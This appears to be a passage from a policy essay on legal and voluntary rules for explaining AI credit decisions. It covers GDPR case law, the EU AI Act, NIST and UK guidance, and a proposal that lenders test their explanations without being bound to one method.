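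A company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, but it did not require this. A counterfactual provides this information, but a SHAP value does not necessarily do so.

The judgment also makes some outside checking possible. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. But the Court did not set a faithfulness test that companies must run before sending an explanation.

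The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, where other EU law does not already provide one. Neither article names a method or sets a test for the explanation. In 2026, lawmakers postponed Article 13 and the other duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027.

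### Voluntary standards

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that its audience should be able to understand those reasons, that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and that the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for. NIST stresses that an accurate explanation is different from an accurate decision. It does not prescribe a method or a pass mark.

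ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published in 2025, describes approaches to explainability for different stakeholders. Firms can use it as a catalogue when choosing a method, but they have no general duty to follow it.

The UK's data protection regulator gives more help with selection in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance advises organisations to decide which types of explanation matter most, given the field, the use and the effect on the person, before they choose a model and any tools to explain it. The types include the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, and what was done to make it fair. The guidance is not binding, and the regulator put it under review after Parliament changed data protection law in June 2025.

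Even the basic terms have different meanings in these documents. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so, and they note that a 2023 NIST document reverses the two. A firm that has to make a model "explainable" should therefore check which meaning its regulator uses.

### A correct reason for a wrong refusal

A lender can accurately explain a bad decision. SHAP correctly described Hall and colleagues' credit card model, but the model often wrongly predicted that customers who had just paid late would default. A letter to one of those customers could give a recent late payment as the main reason for the decision. That would satisfy the duty to give accurate reasons, but the customer could not learn from the letter that the model overreacts to late payments.

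Defenders of these rights can answer that such letters help applicants catch errors. An applicant who has never paid late will see at once that the lender has mixed up two files, and can complain. The lender's validators are responsible for finding out whether the model overreacts, and they have the data to do it.

Google's *Applying existing AI/ML model risk management guidance*, a white paper from before SR 26-2, argues that extensive, ongoing tests of outcomes should be the main way to satisfy regulators that a model is sound. Google has a commercial interest in this position because it sells AI services to banks, but the argument has some merit. If a credit model relied on leaked data such as collection calls, its predictions would soon turn out worse than expected.

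Outcome tests work poorly for refusals, however, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Validators may therefore miss the mistakes that refused applicants want to challenge. A lender could look for these mistakes by approving small loans for a random sample of applicants just below the cut-off.

### Should the law choose the method?

| Instrument | Requires an explanation? | Guides the choice of method? | Requires a test of the explanation? |
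|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | No | No | No |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | To the extent that the firm's own requirements demand | No | No specific test; reviewers may confirm that outputs are "appropriately explainable" |
| Singapore's 2025 draft | Depends on the risk | None in the summary | None in the summary |
| Regulation B (US) | Yes | Describes two acceptable comparisons for credit scores | No specific test, but the reasons must be accurate |
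| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Yes | No, but a statement of what would change the result may be enough | No specific test; an authority or court may examine disputed information |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 86 (EU) | Yes, for certain high-risk uses | No | No specific test |

Most of these rules let firms choose the method. Krishna and colleagues found that many practitioners have no sound way to choose between conflicting explanations, which is one argument for a binding rule. Firms also have an interest in explanations that make them look good. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite researchers who consider post hoc methods ineffective when the two sides have opposing interests, partly because the methods are easy to manipulate and do not give a unique, true reason. Requiring lenders to use the same method would at least make it harder for them to pick the most convenient list of reasons.

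A law that required SHAP for every credit decision would force lenders to give refused applicants explanations that answer the wrong question. Such a law would also be hard to update. US experience with SR 11-7 suggests that banks can follow even non-binding guidance rigidly, so a detailed rule on methods might lead them to run the required software and do nothing more. Firms can face detailed duties even when a regulator leaves the method open. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters describes Singapore's draft as generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, but expects many firms to need major work to comply.

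Regulators could instead require lenders to test their explanations, but let them choose the method that produces them. If a lender tells an applicant that an income of £50,000 would have led to approval, it would have to recalculate the debt ratio with that income, run its model on the new figures and keep the result. If it ranks the reasons for a refusal, it would have to state whom it compared the applicant with and check that the ranking holds when it repeats the calculation. The first check takes one run of the model, and the second could take a few minutes with the software that Hwang and colleagues tested.

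Such a rule has stronger support than requiring a particular method, because it does not depend on agreement about which method is best. It would also fit existing law, since Regulation B already requires accurate reasons and the GDPR requires an account of what the company actually did. It would not stop firms from drawing causal conclusions from a correct attribution. Small lenders might also need their software suppliers to build in the tests, and suppliers may resist if that means opening their models to outsiders. In a 2024 UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.
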